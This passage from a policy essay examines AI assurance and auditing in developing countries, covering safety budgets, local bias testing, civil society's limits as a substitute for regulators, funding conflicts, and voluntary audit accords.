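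Skilled people are scarce as well, and many leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Certification bodies often lack the staff and money to take on AI. Dias also compares public budgets:

| Where | Public money, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States | $82 million |
| United Kingdom | $65 million |
| European Union | $51 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million |
| Brazil | About $7 million |
| India | About $2 million |

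The first four figures are 2025 budgets for AI safety institutes, while those for Brazil and India are initial allocations for trust and safety, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is too large to be explained by this difference alone. India's allocation would pay for at most two audits with moderate assurance, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

A government could require companies to pay for assurance instead, but most developing countries have no AI law that does so. Many policymakers there see regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. They may also fear retaliation. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find it harder than the EU to ignore such threats.

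Other countries' laws create a little of the demand for assurance. One interviewee told Dias that the companies carrying out assurance in the Global South are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of rules such as the AI Act. This supports the view that demand follows legal duties. It also means that a company may test its product for customers in Germany and never test the version it sells at home.

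#### Local groups that do the testing

Some local groups have taken on the work themselves. Evaluators in India adapted BBQ, a widely used set of questions for detecting bias, which covers race, religion and disability but not caste. They checked the existing questions by hand, removed or rewrote some and added others. People then judged whether the questions suited India, and translators checked machine translations in seven Indian languages. The evaluators also had to devise new measures before they could test any models. A company that uses only the original English questions avoids this work, but its tests don't cover caste bias.

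Strict privacy laws can make it harder to find out whether an AI system is harming the people those laws protect. In Kenya, the research organisation AICE Africa struggled to gather the data it needed to assess AI safety because of the country's data protection act and other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. It turned to two technically difficult methods, one of which leaves each person's data on their own device. Dias writes that anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost.

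Somos Civic Lab is developing a form of red teaming for Latin America. It plans to teach policymakers and affected communities about AI, bring them together to deliberate, and then invite developers to improve their systems, though developers can ignore the invitation.

Open-weight models make such work easier because testers can download them without permission, but new professional rules could make it harder. Dias warns that overly demanding standards for assessors could put practitioners in poorer countries out of business, since many have unconventional careers and struggle to get internationally recognised qualifications. For a tester in India, knowing which insults refer to caste may be more useful than a foreign qualification.

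### What civil society can and cannot replace

Here is how far each arrangement does four jobs that a binding regime can do:

| Job | Britain's market | US government tests | White House accord | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a check done | If a buyer insists | If the developer volunteers | If the company keeps its promise | If a group has the time and money |
| See inside the system | By contract | If the developer agrees | By contract | Rarely |
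| Tell the public | If the client agrees | Not promised | Reports go to the board | Yes |
| Punish failure | Only under older laws | No | No | Only through bad publicity |

Civil society is strongest at informing the public. It can also find harms that developers, deployers and regulators would miss, because it doesn't need a client or a developer's permission to start investigating. This works best when the harm is visible from outside, as it was when Grok posted its images publicly.

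Civil society groups can't compel access, order repairs or fine anyone. The reporters who examined Sweden's benefit-fraud model depended on data from a public inspectorate. In a country without one, they might have had only the accounts of people under investigation.

A group in a country with a weak regulator might be able to complain to a regulator elsewhere. Anyone can complain under the EU's AI Act, so a Kenyan charity that found a fault in a system also sold in Europe could send its evidence to a European authority. But the authority could act only on a breach of European law, and it would have no reason to look into harms that occur only in Kenya.

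When regulators are weak, steady coverage may be the hardest part of their work for charities and journalists to replace. A regulator can list every AI tool used in the country's benefits system and inspect a few each month. Charities and journalists choose cases their members or readers care about, and funders like new projects, so a product that attracts little interest but treats a few hundred people badly every year could easily go unexamined for a decade.

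### Who pays for civil society's work

Dias reports that universities and civil society groups in developing countries have restricted access to public funds, and that funders often undervalue ethics, law and the social sciences. These fields help testers work out whether a strange answer is harmless or insulting.

AI companies are an alternative source of support, but taking their help creates a milder version of the auditor's conflict of interest. There is little systematic evidence on how much of civil society's budget they provide, so we have to rely on individual cases. For example, METR's free credits from OpenAI were worth more than ten times what the Stanford project paid for access to commercial models. Few charities could afford that much access themselves. Partnership on AI, which published Dias' report, was founded by Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and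 still has companies among its members. Dias nonetheless urges developers to give assessors access to their data, models and documents, something many companies resist.

Money from a developer probably influences what a group examines next year more than what it finds, and doesn't prove that its findings are wrong. A charity that relies on free credits for one company's chatbot may hesitate to publish a finding that would end those credits, or may test that chatbot more often than rival ones. Groups could help readers judge this influence by stating what share of their budget comes from AI companies, counting free credits as income. Pooled funds like those proposed for hired auditors could also pay for uninvited testing, provided the contributing companies don't choose the projects.

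### Speed and learning as reasons to stay voluntary

The case for voluntary regimes is that they can start quickly and that governments can learn from them before writing rules into law. The accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors, while Illinois gave developers nearly 18 months to prepare. Laws can also be passed before the standards and auditors they depend on are ready, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties and New York City's hiring law.

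But a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Companies can also stay out, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories. Those that joined can leave when an audit might delay an important launch, which may be when other people most need the audit.

The argument from learning is better in principle, but somebody outside the companies has to see the results. According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, and the accord leaves open whether its measures could become law. Legislators could write a better law if they knew which records auditors had asked for, which ones companies had refused, and how long each part of the work took. If that information goes only to six boards, legislators will learn much less from the experiment than the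 companies will.

Britain has the longest experience with voluntary AI assurance, and its record suggests that progress is slow when nobody has a deadline. Five years after its first roadmap, it has useful guidance and a sizeable industry, but in 2025 the government was still arranging for someone to draft a code of ethics for assessors.

The accord would be a much better trial if each company also published its auditor's name, the scope of the work, who is paying for it and any request for access that the company refused. None of this would reveal a trade secret or a dangerous test result. Illinois would then have most of a year to study six examples before its own audits become compulsory.
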